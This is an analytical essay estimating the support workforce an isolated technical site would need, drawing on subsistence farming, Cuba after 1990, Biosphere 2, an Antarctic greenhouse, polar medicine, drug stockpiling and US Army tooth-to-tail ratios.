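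In low-income countries, where many farmers work with hand tools and little fertilizer, agriculture employs more than half of all workers, compared with 1.2 percent in the United States. If 40 to 50 percent of residents work, the low-income share implies roughly 0.2 to 0.3 farm workers per resident, or 2,000 to 3,000 in a town of 10,000. Some of these workers grow export crops, and many are idle between planting and harvest, so the estimate overstates the year-round labor needed to feed residents. But the town may still need that many farm workers, because harvesting by hand takes nearly everyone for the same few weeks.

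If the town farmed by hand and without fertilizer, it would need about 3,600 hectares and 900 full-time workers for its grain alone, compared with about five workers with machines. This assumes that the wheat yield drops to 1 tonne per hectare, seed takes 15 percent of the crop, storage losses stay the same, and hoeing, reaping with sickles and threshing take 500 hours per hectare.

### Cuba after 1990

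Cuba's farms lost much of their fertilizer, pesticide and fuel supply within a few years. In 1989 Cuba had more tractors per person than any other country in Latin America, according to SourceWatch's *Organic Agriculture in Cuba During the Special Period*, a wiki article. It also imported 57 percent of its food and used 30 percent of its farmland for sugarcane, mostly for export. Most of its tractors, harvesters, fertilizer and pesticides came from the Soviet Union and its allies, according to Horizonte Cubano's *An Examination of Cuba's Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)*. When that trade collapsed, imports of fertilizer and pesticides fell by about 80 percent and the petroleum available to farms fell by half. The government declared a "Special Period in Peacetime" in 1990 and rationed food, fuel and electricity, according to the University of Florida's *Cuba's Agriculture*.

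*Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* cites surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos in which average intake fell from 2,899 kcal a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, a drop of more than a third. A research review, *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, links an epidemic of neuropathy, or nerve damage, to the shortage of foods containing B vitamins. It also reports that food imports fell by almost 50 percent between 1989 and 1993. Cubans lost imported food at the same time as the fuel and fertilizer to grow their own, and the intake figures don't show how much each loss contributed to the hunger.

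Cuban farmers went back to draft animals. Oxen did most of the farm work during a slow recovery that lasted until the late 1990s, according to Cuba Journal. Oxen save diesel but use more labor and land, because each team needs a driver and each animal needs pasture or fodder all year. The change outlasted the crisis, and Raúl Castro was still promoting oxen over tractors after hurricanes hit the island in 2008.

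Accounts differ on how far Cuban farming recovered. Monthly Review's *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* (2012) calls the island a world-class case of ecological agriculture and reports that food production per person grew 4.2 percent a year from 1996 through 2005, the best record in the region. That would be a rise of about half over the decade, but part of it was recovery, since the article also reports that Cuba had the region's worst record during the collapse. By 2023, however, the country was importing nearly all its staple foods, up from 80 percent before the pandemic, according to Fertilizer Daily's *Cuba faced agricultural crisis due to the shortages of seeds, fertilizer* (2023). A farmer in Artemisa province told the outlet that he had bad tractors and no fuel, and tilled with oxen.

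Cuba kept about half of its farm fuel, about half of its food imports and a large stock of tractors to strip for parts, and it had millions of people who could move into farm work. A site of a few thousand technicians that lost all its supplies would be in a worse position.

### Biosphere 2

The closest thing to a measured case of people growing nearly all their own food is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona where eight people lived from September 1991 to September 1993. *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) reports that the 0.2-hectare farm supplied about 80 percent of the crew's food. The rest came from seed stock and from crops grown inside before the doors closed, according to Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014).

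Growing, processing and cooking food and tending animals took about 45 percent of the Biosphere 2 crew's time. Crew member Mark Nelson, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Biosphere 2 What Really Happened*, puts farming at 25 percent, cooking at 12 percent and animals at 9 percent. He calls these shares of waking time, but they are probably shares of working time, because the jobs on his list, including research and report writing, add up to 96 percent, with media interviews in the remainder. He also says that growing food took everyone three to four hours a day, five days a week. If those hours cover both crops and animals, adding cooking brings food work to 20 to 27 hours a week per person, or half to two-thirds of a 40-hour job.

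Even so, the crew went hungry, averaging about 2,200 kcal a day over the two years and only about 1,800 in the first month. Crew members lost 9 to 22 percent of their body weight in the first six months, and the heaviest man went from 94.5 kg to 67.5 kg within a year. The diet was also low in fat and high in fiber, and the crew's blood pressure and cholesterol fell. The building's glass and frame blocked at least half of the sunlight, both winters were unusually cloudy, and mites destroyed much of the white potato crop. The second-year wheat crop averaged 0.14 kg per square meter (1.4 tonnes per hectare), less than half the yield assumed in the calorie budget. Sweet potatoes did far better and supplied more than a quarter of the farm's calories.

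Some of the labor went into tasks that a large farm would mechanize. Silverstone and Nelson had trouble finding processing equipment of the right size, because laboratory machines were too small and agricultural ones too big, so the crew used the largest laboratory equipment available. The fastest way they found to shell beans was to put them in a sack and hit it with a mallet. A group of eight is too small to make full use of a combine, and even a group of 800 might struggle to make full use of a complete set of farm machinery. Food work therefore requires a fixed minimum of equipment as well as staff.

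The farm also depended on a building made by other people and run on outside energy. Allen and Nelson (1999), in *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)*, list 120 pumps and 50 air handlers, and say that maintaining all the technical systems took less than one person-week per week. That is low, but both men helped to run the project, and the crew had new equipment and a stock of spare parts. Oxygen loss was the greater threat. Microbes in the rich farm soil turned oxygen into carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the process, and the unsealed concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide. The oxygen level fell from 20.9 percent to 14.2 percent in 16 months. One day the crew's doctor found that he couldn't add a column of numbers, and the project trucked in oxygen.

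Allen and Nelson say that a second crew fed itself completely during a six-month stay in 1994, after the project had added artificial lights and planting space. This suggests that some of the first crew's hunger came from poor light and inexperience. It is weaker evidence about labor, which the added lights may or may not have reduced.

### The EDEN ISS greenhouse in Antarctica

EDEN ISS was a greenhouse in two shipping containers that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) installed near Neumayer Station III, a German research base in Antarctica, to test food production for space missions. It had 12.5 square meters of growing area under LED lamps. In 2018 a dedicated operator joined the nine-person winter crew to run it. *Biomass Production of the EDEN ISS Space Greenhouse in Antarctica* (Zabel, Zeidler and colleagues, 2020) reports a harvest of 268 kg in about nine months, mostly cucumbers,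 lettuce, tomatoes and leafy greens.

That is a high yield for such a small space, but salad vegetables contain little energy. At about 200 kcal per kilogram, the harvest would have met one adult's calorie needs for three weeks. DLR's *A bountiful harvest in Antarctica* (2023) reports that the greenhouse produced 1,014 kg between 2018 and 2022, which would have fed the same person for less than three months.

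In 2019, volunteers from the station crew ran the greenhouse alongside their own jobs, with help by video and email from experts in Bremen. *Crew time and workload in the EDEN ISS greenhouse in Antarctica* (Zeidler, Woeckner and colleagues, 2021) reports 548.5 hours of work on site and 146 hours, about a fifth of the total, in Bremen. This work produced 110 kg of food, at 6.3 hours per kilogram. At that rate, growing 2,500 kcal of these vegetables would take 79 hours of labor, so nobody could live on them. The experts spent another 89 hours preparing for the next season.

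A practiced crew would probably do better than the 2019 figure. The volunteers had three days of training, none of it involving plants, and their hours include a 400-meter walk to the greenhouse through Antarctic weather. Zabel and colleagues' *Implications of different plant cultivation techniques for food production in space* (2020) reports 21 to 84 minutes per kilogram for the lettuce and dwarf tomatoes grown in 2018, counting routine cultivation and maintenance but not repairs or experiments. Even at 21 minutes, growing 300 grams of vegetables a day for each of 10,000 people would occupy nearly 200 full-time workers, compared with nine in the open-field estimate. Lettuce also took 115 to 311 kWh of electricity per kilogram.

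### Food support workers per resident

These cases give a rough range for food's contribution to *a*, the number of support workers per resident, at each of three boundaries.

If the site ships in all its food, the remaining work is mostly storage, cooking and cleaning. Neumayer's nine-person winter crew includes one cook, or 0.11 cooks per person, and in Biosphere 2 each person cooked one day in eight. Larger kitchens need fewer people per meal. The United States has 0.04 restaurant and canteen jobs per resident, which is a reasonable low figure for a town, although it includes part-time jobs and Americans often cook at home.

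Growing the food on mechanized farms with imported fuel, fertilizer and parts requires few workers. Farming takes between 0.002 and 0.008 workers per resident, and food processing takes about 0.005 if the town can match the productivity of American factories. A small town probably can't, but even if both figures doubled, the total would be less than 0.03 workers per resident.

If nothing comes in from outside, the range starts at about 0.25, based on hand farming in low-income countries plus some processing and cooking. It reaches about 0.5 in Biosphere 2, where the crew still had electricity and machines made elsewhere. A population large enough to make its own tractors and fertilizer could farm with far fewer people, but the total would have to include the workers in those factories.

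The last column of the table applies the formula to 3,000 technicians, assuming that half of all residents work and that support other than food takes 0.2 workers per resident.

| Case | Food support workers per resident | People needed for 3,000 technicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food shipped in | 0.04 to 0.11 | 11,500 to 15,800 |
| Mechanized farming, inputs shipped in | 0.05 to 0.12 | 12,000 to 16,700 |
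| Nothing shipped in, no local industry | 0.25 to 0.5 | 60,000 to no possible population |

No population size is possible once food production takes 0.3 workers per resident, which brings *a* to 0.5. Much hand farming needs close to that many workers, and other support would also need more people if imports stopped. A site can grow its own food with little extra labor as long as diesel and fertilizer keep arriving.

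## Doctors and medicines for a small isolated workforce

A small site's doctor is part of its fixed minimum staff, so the ratio of doctors to people in an ordinary population is a poor guide to how many it needs. Rich countries have roughly 4 doctors and 9 nurses per 1,000 people, and the world average is a little under 2 doctors and about 4 nurses. At the rich-country rate, a site of 50 people would have a fifth of a doctor and a site of 500 would have two. In practice each might well have one, or 20 doctors per 1,000 people at the smaller site and 2 per 1,000 at the larger.

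That doctor is probably a generalist, because surgery, anesthesia, obstetrics, dentistry and laboratory work each take separate training, and a small population gives each specialist very little to do. The table applies rough rates for an ordinary population to sites of three sizes. The rate for operations is the minimum that the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery, an international panel, recommended in 2015. The caesarean figures include only medically necessary ones, about one birth in ten.

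| Event | Yearly rate per 1,000 people | Site of 50 | Site of 500 | Town of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appendicitis | 1 | one in 20 years | one in 2 years | 10 a year |
| Operations of all kinds | 50 | 2 or 3 a year | 25 a year | 500 a year |
| Births | 12 | one in 20 months | 6 a year | 120 a year |
| Necessary caesareans | 1.2 | one in 17 years | one in 20 months | 12 a year |

A surgeon at the site of 500 would operate once every two weeks, and less often if the residents were healthy adults. In the town of 10,000, a surgeon would have a reasonable workload of ten operations a week. But the commission also recommended at least 20 surgeons, anesthetists and obstetricians in total per 100,000 people, which gives the town two, too few to have one of each. Even three would leave gaps, since nobody can be on call every night of the year. Two of each would be six specialists,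 three times the commission's rate, so most of these posts are also fixed minimum staff.

### Leonid Rogozov and Jerri Nielsen

A site with one doctor has nobody to treat the doctor. In the winter of 1961, the Soviet Antarctic station Novolazarevskaya had 12 residents. Its only doctor, the surgeon Leonid Rogozov, also worked as a meteorologist and driver. In April he developed appendicitis. The ship that had brought the crew would not return for a year, and snowstorms ruled out flying.

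*Auto-appendectomy in the Antarctic*, by Neil Bermel and the surgeon's son, Vladislav Rogozov, describes how Leonid Rogozov removed his own appendix under local anesthetic after antibiotics and cooling failed. A meteorologist handed him instruments, a mechanic held a mirror and adjusted the lamp, and the station director stood by in case either of them felt faint. The mirror reversed everything, so he worked mostly by touch, without gloves. He accidentally cut into his bowel and sewed it up. As he weakened, he rested for 20 to 25 seconds every few minutes. The operation took an hour and 45 minutes, and he was back at his normal duties within two weeks.

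Novolazarevskaya had the equivalent of 83 doctors per 1,000 people, about 20 times the rate of a rich country. Luckily, its doctor was a surgeon and could reach the part of his own body that needed an operation. He could not have operated on himself with a head injury.

In 1999 Jerri Nielsen, the only doctor among the 41 people wintering at the US station at the South Pole, found a lump in her breast. She biopsied it herself with help from colleagues who had no medical training, and specialists in the United States examined images of the cells. In July a US Air Force plane dropped drugs and equipment by parachute, and Nielsen began chemotherapy while still the station's doctor. Another plane took her out in October, before flights normally resumed. Her treatment also depended on off-site pathologists, cancer specialists, drug makers and aircrews.

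### Screening, evacuation and telemedicine

The US Antarctic Program runs clinics at its stations rather than full hospitals. *More and Better Science in Antarctica Through Increased Logistical Effectiveness* (2012), a review by the U.S. Antarctic Program Blue Ribbon Panel for the White House and the National Science Foundation, found that the clinics had neither the staff nor the equipment to treat major illnesses or severe injuries. To reduce the number of people who will need such treatment, the program requires everyone to pass a physical examination and medical tests before going.

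According to the panel, most medical crises and evacuations result from injuries, acute illnesses and other conditions that screening could not have predicted. By contrast, *The Epidemiology of Maritime Patients Requiring Medical Evacuation*, a literature review, cites a study in which conditions unrelated to the job accounted for 70 percent of medical evacuations from oil platforms on the US Gulf Coast. In that study, preexisting conditions were much more likely than workplace injuries to lead to an evacuation. A plausible explanation is that the Antarctic program has already turned away people with known conditions, while many platform workers had conditions that had not yet been found.

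Stations can rely on evacuation for much of what screening misses, at least when aircraft can fly. In August 2025, during the Antarctic winter, a New Zealand Air Force Hercules evacuated three people from the US base at McMurdo, one of whom needed urgent care. Stations that are harder to evacuate have to provide more care themselves. Aircraft cannot evacuate anyone from India's Maitri station from March to November, and the station has an operating theater, an X-ray unit and a basic laboratory, according to *Reasons for medical consultation among members of the Indian Scientific Expeditions*. Staff may have to keep a patient alive for a long time before a plane arrives. *Arctic & Antarctic dermatology*, a review of polar medicine, notes that blizzards can delay transfers and that some evacuations involve several changes of transport and negotiations between governments.

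Telemedicine lets a station's doctor consult specialists elsewhere by satellite, so one generalist can draw on dozens of specialties. It can't provide a second person to help physically with treatment, and it stops working if the satellite link fails.

Short stays reduce the need for medical staff at least as much as screening does. Someone who goes to Antarctica for a year can see a dentist before leaving and put off a knee operation until they return. Suppose a screened worker has a 2 percent chance each year of an illness the clinic can't treat. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such illness is about 45 percent, even if the yearly risk never rises with age.

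### Children and old people

These methods work badly in a town where people are born and grow old. Employers can screen job applicants but not the children born in the town. In the United States, about 20 of every 100,000 children develop type 1 diabetes each year, so a town with 2,500 children would have a new case every two years on average, and each of those children would need insulin for life. Doctors in rich countries diagnose 5 or 6 new cancers per 1,000 people a year, mostly in older people, which would be 50 to 60 a year in a town of 10,000.

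A few families have lived in Antarctica. Villa Las Estrellas, a Chilean settlement on King George Island, had a school, and long-term residents, including children, had to have their appendix out before they arrived. This worked because families typically stayed for about two years and hospitals in Chile could do the surgery. Evacuation also requires a hospital elsewhere. A town that has to treat everyone itself needs its own surgeon, cancer ward and nursing home.

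Rich countries have 0.013 doctors and nurses per resident. Health and social care as a whole, including hospital cleaners, laboratory staff and carers for old people, provides about a tenth of jobs in those countries, or 0.05 per resident if half of residents work. If other support takes 0.3 workers per resident, a settlement with 3,000 technicians needs about 16,000 residents when only doctors and nurses are counted, and 20,000 when all health and care workers are. A mining camp avoids much of this increase by sending sick and retired workers home.

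### How drugs are made and where they run short

None of those figures includes the people who make medicines. Chemical plants produce key starting materials, and other plants turn these into active ingredients, the compounds that have the medical effect. Drug factories then mix the active ingredients with fillers and press them into tablets, or dissolve them and fill vials.

Pressing the tablets, the final step, takes very little labor per patient. If 500 people in a town take one diabetes tablet a day, they use 182,500 a year. A modest industrial press can make 100,000 an hour, so the town needs less than two hours of pressing a year. But it can't employ a press operator for two hours a year, let alone staff the chemical plants that make the ingredients. Drug making therefore has the same problem as the tractor factory, and has it for hundreds of products.

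Sterile injectables are harder to make than tablets. An injection bypasses the skin and gut, which normally keep microbes out, so workers have to fill the vials in clean rooms and check each batch for contamination. Insulin takes more steps, because manufacturers also produce it in genetically engineered microbes, purify it and keep it refrigerated until it reaches the patient. Three companies, Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi, make around 90 percent of the world's insulin.

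Even large, rich countries have trouble keeping all their drugs in stock. The US Pharmacopeia (USP), a nonprofit that sets drug standards, counted 75 drugs on the American regulator's shortage list at the end of 2025, down from 98 a year earlier (Eglovitch, *USP: Drug shortages declined in 2025*, 2026). About seven in ten were sterile products, and over 64 percent of the shortages had lasted more than three years. USP also found that 44 percent of the drugs had at least one key starting material that only one country makes, usually China or India (Pharmacy Times, *Drug Shortages Are Declining, But Persistent Supply Chain Vulnerabilities Continue*, 2026).

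The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists uses a broader definition and gets a longer list. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reported that the society counted 227 active shortages in the second quarter of 2026, up for the third quarter in a row but below the peak of 323 in early 2024. New shortages fell to 89 in 2025, the fewest since 2006, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New drug shortages hit 20-year low*, but the total stays high because old shortages don't end. In Austria, drug wholesalers report long-running supply problems with about a third of diabetes medicines, according to PHAGO's *Aktuell täglich 81.000 Medikamentenpackungen von Lieferproblemen betroffen* (2026), a press release from their trade association.

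Five injectable drugs that an isolated clinic would want have each been in shortage for more than ten years, according to McGovern's *Why 5 Injectable Drugs Have Been in Shortage* (2026). They are atropine, which speeds up a slow heart; cefotaxime, an antibiotic; fentanyl, a painkiller; epinephrine, which treats severe allergic reactions and cardiac arrest; and lidocaine, a local anesthetic like the procaine that Rogozov used.

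A shortage on these lists usually means that hospitals ration a drug or substitute another, and patients can often still get treatment. USP also attributes the shortages partly to the low prices of these old drugs, which give manufacturers little reason to invest in spare capacity or better quality control. A remote site that needs a few hundred vials and can pay ten times the usual price might therefore get them while a large hospital waits. A site that had lost the outside economy altogether could not buy them at any price.

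### How long stored drugs last

The best evidence on storage comes from the US military, which keeps large stocks of drugs and wants to avoid replacing them every few years. Under the Shelf Life Extension Program, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since 1986 tested lots (production batches) from these stocks as they approach their expiration dates. The drugs stay sealed in their original containers under controlled conditions. FDA laboratories check potency and properties such as impurities, acidity and how well a tablet dissolves, and chemists use the results to predict how long the lot will remain within specification. If the prediction is more than a year, the lot gets a new expiration date and stays in storage until the next test.

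*Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) analyzed 3,005 lots of 122 drug products. The FDA extended the expiration dates of 88 percent of the lots, by an average of 66 months. American drugs generally have labeled shelf lives of 12 to 60 months. A drug with a three-year label and an average extension would last about eight and a half years. The true average may be longer, because the military stopped testing almost half of the extended lots before they failed.

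The gains varied widely around the average. Potassium iodide granules gained 254 months, while capsules of a blood pressure drug gained only 19. For ten of the products, most lots failed the first test, and the FDA extended only 23 of their 83 lots. Lots of the same drug also differed, so Lyon and colleagues concluded that only periodic testing of each lot can assure its quality. That requires chemists and a laboratory, as *Threats posed by stockpiles of expired pharmaceuticals in low- and middle-income countries* points out for Uganda and other poor countries. A small site without a laboratory could still use its old tablets, but it couldn't be sure which ones still worked.

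Some drugs last for decades. *Expired Medication*, a paper on drug waste, cites a test of eight medicines 28 to 40 years out of date. Of their 14 active ingredients, 12 were still at least 90 percent intact.

A crewed trip to Mars poses a similar storage problem, since it may take 24 to 36 months without resupply. In *Expiration analysis of the International Space Station formulary for exploration mission planning*, Diaz, Ives and colleagues (2024) obtained the station's 2023 drug list from NASA and looked up each product's labeled shelf life in four international registries. They found figures for 91 of 106 drugs. Even with the longest shelf life listed for each, 54 of the 91 would expire within 36 months and 14 within 24. With the shortest, 89 would expire within 36 months.

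Diaz and colleagues tested no drugs and relied on label dates, and the military data suggest that many of the 54 would still work. They also note that the real position could be worse than the labels imply, because NASA repackages the drugs, which can shorten their life, and a drug may already be a year old when NASA packs it. Epinephrine has been in short supply for a decade, and by its label it is also one of the hardest drugs to stockpile, since the two epinephrine products on the list have labeled shelf lives of at most 24 months.

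### What a few thousand people could make, store and import

A community of 3,000 technicians and perhaps 15,000 residents could staff a small hospital. Its doctors could deliver babies, perform caesareans, remove appendixes, set fractures and pull teeth. The community's workshops could probably make saline, rehydration salts, disinfectant alcohol and oxygen, and residents could donate blood.

The town might manage a little more in an emergency. During the Second World War, Eva Saxl, a Czech refugee with diabetes in Shanghai, and her husband extracted insulin from the pancreases of water buffalo, which kept her and a couple of hundred other patients alive. They worked in a borrowed laboratory and used buffalo slaughtered in the city. A year's insulin for one patient took the glands of dozens of animals, so a town with 300 dairy cows could not slaughter enough of them to treat more than a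 few people.

A stockpile would supply many common drugs for five to ten years if the community bought them fresh and kept them sealed and cool. In the military tests, tablets of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin stayed usable for an average of 55 months past their expiration dates, the anesthetic ketamine for 64 months and prefilled morphine syringes for 89. Stockpiling these drugs would take some money and shelf space but almost no labor.

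The community would still have to import insulin, vaccines, most cancer drugs, test reagents and spare parts for its X-ray machine. Unopened insulin keeps for two to three years in a refrigerator. If shipments stopped, some residents with type 1 diabetes would probably die within a few years, even though the community still had plenty of antibiotics and a working operating room.

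## Transport, supply and administration in armies

Armies have counted their support labor for about a century, because a force of limited size that sends more truck drivers abroad can send fewer infantry. Their tooth-to-tail ratio compares the number of troops in combat duties (the tooth) with the number in all other duties (the tail). If combat soldiers are the core workers, the support ratio is the tail divided by the tooth.

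American planners in the First World War underestimated the share of support troops in their army. When the United States entered the war, they expected support troops to make up 20 percent of the force in France, and by September 1917 they had raised the estimate to 33 percent. *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath 2007), which counts the force unit by unit, puts the actual share in November 1918 at 47 percent. That figure includes the drivers, mechanics and clerks within combat divisions. Troops serving outside those divisions made up about 35 percent of the force.

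### McGrath's four categories

McGrath studied seven American deployments between 1918 and 2005, using lists of the units present and tables of the posts in each type of unit. He classified each company as a whole but split battalions and larger units into parts.

He sorted troops into four categories. Combat troops include infantry, tank crews, artillery and combat engineers. Logistics troops supply, repair, transport and treat the rest of the force. Life support troops build and run the bases, including the finance offices and recreation facilities. Headquarters troops are the staffs of every unit larger than a company, along with most signals and intelligence units. He classified troops by task, so military police appear in all four categories. Those guarding convoys count as combat troops, those directing traffic as headquarters troops, those running prisoner-of-war camps as logistics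 troops and those running prisons for American soldiers as life support troops.

The table gives his results as percentages of each force. It combines logistics and life support because older records often don't separate them. The support ratios in the last column follow from the combat percentages.

| Deployment | Combat | Logistics and life support | Headquarters | Support workers per combat soldier |
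| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, 1918 | 53 | 39 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Europe, 1945 | 39 | 45 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 33 | 43 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Germany, 1974 | 27 | 35 | 38 | 2.7 |
| Persian Gulf, 1991 | 30 | 42 | 28 | 2.3 |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 2005, with contractors | 25 | 56 | 18 | 3.0 |

Since 1941, combat troops have made up between 25 and 39 percent of the force, a narrower range than popular accounts suggest. Commentators on Vietnam often claim ten support soldiers for every one in combat, which would leave about 30,000 combat soldiers among the 324,000 Army troops there in April 1968. The seven divisions in the country had about 68,000 combat soldiers, and McGrath's full count is about 114,000.

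### The boundary in Iraq

The 2005 figure of 25 percent depends on who is inside the boundary. McGrath gives enough detail to move the boundary outward in steps.

| Boundary | People inside | Combat share (percent) | Support workers per combat soldier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One armored division | 17,000 | 49 | 1.0 |
| Army troops in Iraq | 135,000 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Adding contractors in Iraq | 193,000 | 28 | 2.6 |
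| Adding the Army's base in Kuwait | 223,000 | 25 | 3.0 |
| The whole active Army, without contractors | 469,000 | 11 | about 8 |

Combat troops made up 40 percent of the soldiers inside Iraq, the second-highest share since 1918. The highest was 42 percent in Korea in 1953, when the Army kept many of its support troops in Japan. When contractors and the Kuwait base are included, the combat share in Iraq is the lowest of any deployment in the study.

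The last row is misleading because it counts only combat troops in Iraq as core workers, so an infantry battalion training in Texas would count as support. The same problem affects McGrath's other comparisons with the whole Army. He says combat troops have generally been 10 to 20 percent of it, but three of his six cases since 1941 are below 10 percent, and the lowest, 6.5 percent in 1974, counts only combat troops in Germany. A fairer estimate for 1974 starts from all the Army's divisions, which held 28 percent of its soldiers. If 45 percent of the troops in each division were combat troops, as in the armored divisions in Germany, combat troops in divisions made up about 13 percent of the Army, or one for about every seven support soldiers. Including combat troops outside the divisions would slightly lower the number of support soldiers per combat soldier.

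Gansler and Lucyshyn (2014), in *Improving the DoD's Tooth-to-Tail Ratio*, report that 17 percent of all American active-duty personnel had combat specialties in 2011, compared with an average of 26 percent in a survey of 29 countries. That is 4.9 and 2.8 support personnel per combat specialist, excluding civilians and contractors. Counts of a whole military include the schools that train replacements, which a site would need if it had to last for decades. Counts of a single deployment leave out most of these schools.

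### Support work that the counts miss

Combat units do some support work themselves. Commanders take soldiers from rifle companies to do jobs that the unit has no posts for, which the Army calls taking labor "out of hide." These soldiers are still listed as combat troops, so unit lists undercount support workers. McGrath looked for accounts of the practice but couldn't measure it from documents. If a tenth of the combat troops in Europe in 1945 were doing support work at any one time, the support ratio there was 1.8, not 1.6.

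*The Tooth to Tail Ratio* (Carter, 1997), written by a lieutenant colonel arguing for more support troops, explains why combat units end up short of support. In Carter's account, Army planners decide on the number of combat units, add support units according to fixed rules, and compare the total with the number of soldiers the Army is allowed to have. If the total is too high, they remove support units. The work remains, and the Army often looks to civilian employees, contractors or the host country to do it, although its planning process doesn't count the civilian employees or contractors. A low official support ratio may therefore reflect a limit on the number of soldiers more than a small need for support.

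Contractors are the largest group hidden in this way. McGrath estimates that 58,000 worked for the American military in Iraq in January 2005, about 30,000 in logistics and the rest in life support, though he notes that estimates vary. *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Peters 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, finds that contractors often made up half or more of the Defense Department's presence in the two countries. Afghanistan had 22,562 contractors in late 2020, of whom 35 percent were Americans and 8 percent were armed guards. About 4,000 American troops were reportedly there that December, which would mean more than five contractors per soldier, but the two counts are from different months and troops were leaving quickly.

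*By the Numbers* (2016), which summarizes an earlier edition of the congressional report, gives 28,600 contractors and 8,730 American troops in Afghanistan in March 2016, or 3.3 contractors per soldier. In Iraq that July, there were about 2,500 contractors and 4,087 troops, or 0.6 per soldier. Even if every American soldier in Afghanistan had been a combat soldier, which is certainly false, the support ratio there would have been higher than any in McGrath's study. Some of the contractors may have worked for allied or Afghan forces, which would lower the ratio.

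The large number of contractors in Afghanistan may have been partly due to a cap on troops that didn't apply to contractors. In 2017 the American commander there, General John Nicholson, told the Senate that he had to replace soldiers with contractors to stay within the cap. Peters finds that the ratio of contractors to troops did rise between 2012 and 2017, but says it is hard to tell whether this supports Nicholson's claim, because the withdrawal of troops also raised the ratio.

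### Why the tail grew

McGrath attributes the largest change, the fall in the combat share from 53 percent in 1918 to 39 percent in 1945, to trucks and tanks. Vehicles increase the need for support. In 1945 logistics took up 21 percent of an American armored division and 14 percent of an infantry division. Later vehicles needed even more support. The M1 tank, for example, used three times as much fuel as the tank it replaced.

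The size of the fall is doubtful, though. McGrath counted all 241,613 engineers outside the divisions in 1918 as combat troops, but acknowledges that some maintained railroads. If all these engineers were counted as logistics troops instead, the combat share in 1918 would have been about 40 percent, nearly the same as in 1945. The 1918 force in France could also use existing ports and railways, while the force that landed in 1944 had to bring or build much of what it needed.

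Headquarters grew faster than logistics. In 1776 an infantry regiment of 733 men had 13 officers and specialists in its headquarters. By 1945 headquarters made up 16 percent of the force in Europe, partly because the Army had moved many battalions out of divisions and regiments so it could assign them wherever they were needed. Each independent battalion required its own staff, and the Army created further headquarters to control them. The share reached 38 percent in Germany in 1974 and had fallen to 24 percent of the soldiers in Iraq by 2005. McGrath's full count gives 18 percent for Iraq only because it includes contractors in the total.

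In 1974 Congress adopted an amendment, sponsored by Senator Sam Nunn, that required 18,000 fewer noncombat troops in Europe, 12,175 of them from the Army, and allowed the services to replace them with combat troops. The Army chose to replace them, which by McGrath's calculation would have raised the combat share in Germany from 27 to 34 percent and lowered the support ratio from 2.7 to 1.9. Some of the support force evidently existed by custom rather than need. But many senior Army officials thought the cuts had gone too far, and the Army made room for new combat divisions largely by moving some logistics and combat units into the reserves. The active Army then had fewer support posts, but it would still need those units in a war.

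The evidence on whether technology reduces the share of support troops is mixed. Brigades built around the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle, had digital command systems, and headquarters made up 18 percent of their troops, compared with 25 percent in the older armored division. But logistics rose from 26 to 30 percent, and it made up 33 percent of the tank and infantry brigades that the Army designed soon afterward. In both designs, some of the increase came from moving supply units from the division into the brigade. The National Research Council's *The Current Logistics Picture* (2014) concluded that there was no "logistics silver bullet." Automating combat jobs would not necessarily lower the ratio of support to combat troops either. A tank with two crew members instead of four would burn about as much fuel, so the ratio would rise, just as a power station's employment multiplier rises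 when it cuts its own staff.

### What carries over to a fixed site

Unlike a power station, an army moves and fires ammunition. The National Research Council reports a 2008 Army simulation that estimated that a heavy brigade, with tanks and armored infantry, needed 703 tons of supplies a day.

| Supply | Tons per day | Share of total (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel | 338 | 48 |
| Water | 243 | 35 |
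| Ammunition | 45 | 6 |
| Food | 23 | 3 |
| Everything else | 53 | 8 |

An artillery brigade needed less in total, 464 tons, but 176 tons of that was ammunition. A hydroelectric station beside a river could manage with almost no deliveries of fuel, water or ammunition, which make up 89 percent of the heavy brigade's tonnage. Sites that burn diesel for heat, such as Antarctic stations, would still need fuel deliveries. Tonnage is only a rough guide to labor, since sorting, storing and installing a ton of spare parts takes far more work than pumping a ton of water.

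Armies also have to protect their support workers. In Iraq in 2005, the equivalent of two combat brigades guarded bases and convoys, which left fewer combat troops for other missions. A plant in a peaceful region might need a few security guards.

Some of the support at large bases goes toward comfort. At their peak, the neighboring American and British camps of Leatherneck and Bastion in Afghanistan housed more than 40,000 troops on about ten square miles. The National Research Council describes how bases in Iraq and Afghanistan acquired shops, fast food, recreation facilities and air conditioning, and how by the end of the Iraq war considerable effort went into running and guarding the bases. An army under pressure can manage with less support for a few months. When the US Army ran short of infantry in Europe in the winter of 1944–45, it took men from supply and headquarters units, and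 its campaign continued. This gives little indication of how long those units could have gone without the men.

For these reasons the military ratio may be too high for a power station, but it also leaves out much of the labor that a station depends on. It excludes the farmers who grow the rations and the workers who build the trucks. In the Second World War, American leaders limited the Army to 89 divisions partly to keep enough workers in industry. The ratio also excludes soldiers' families and the people who staff the schools and hospitals in their towns.

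With those limits, McGrath's figures since 1941 give a support ratio between 1.6 and 3. Everyone in an army has a job, so *p* is 1 and *a* is the share in support, between 0.61 and 0.75. At those values, 3,000 technicians would need a total workforce of 7,700 to 12,000.

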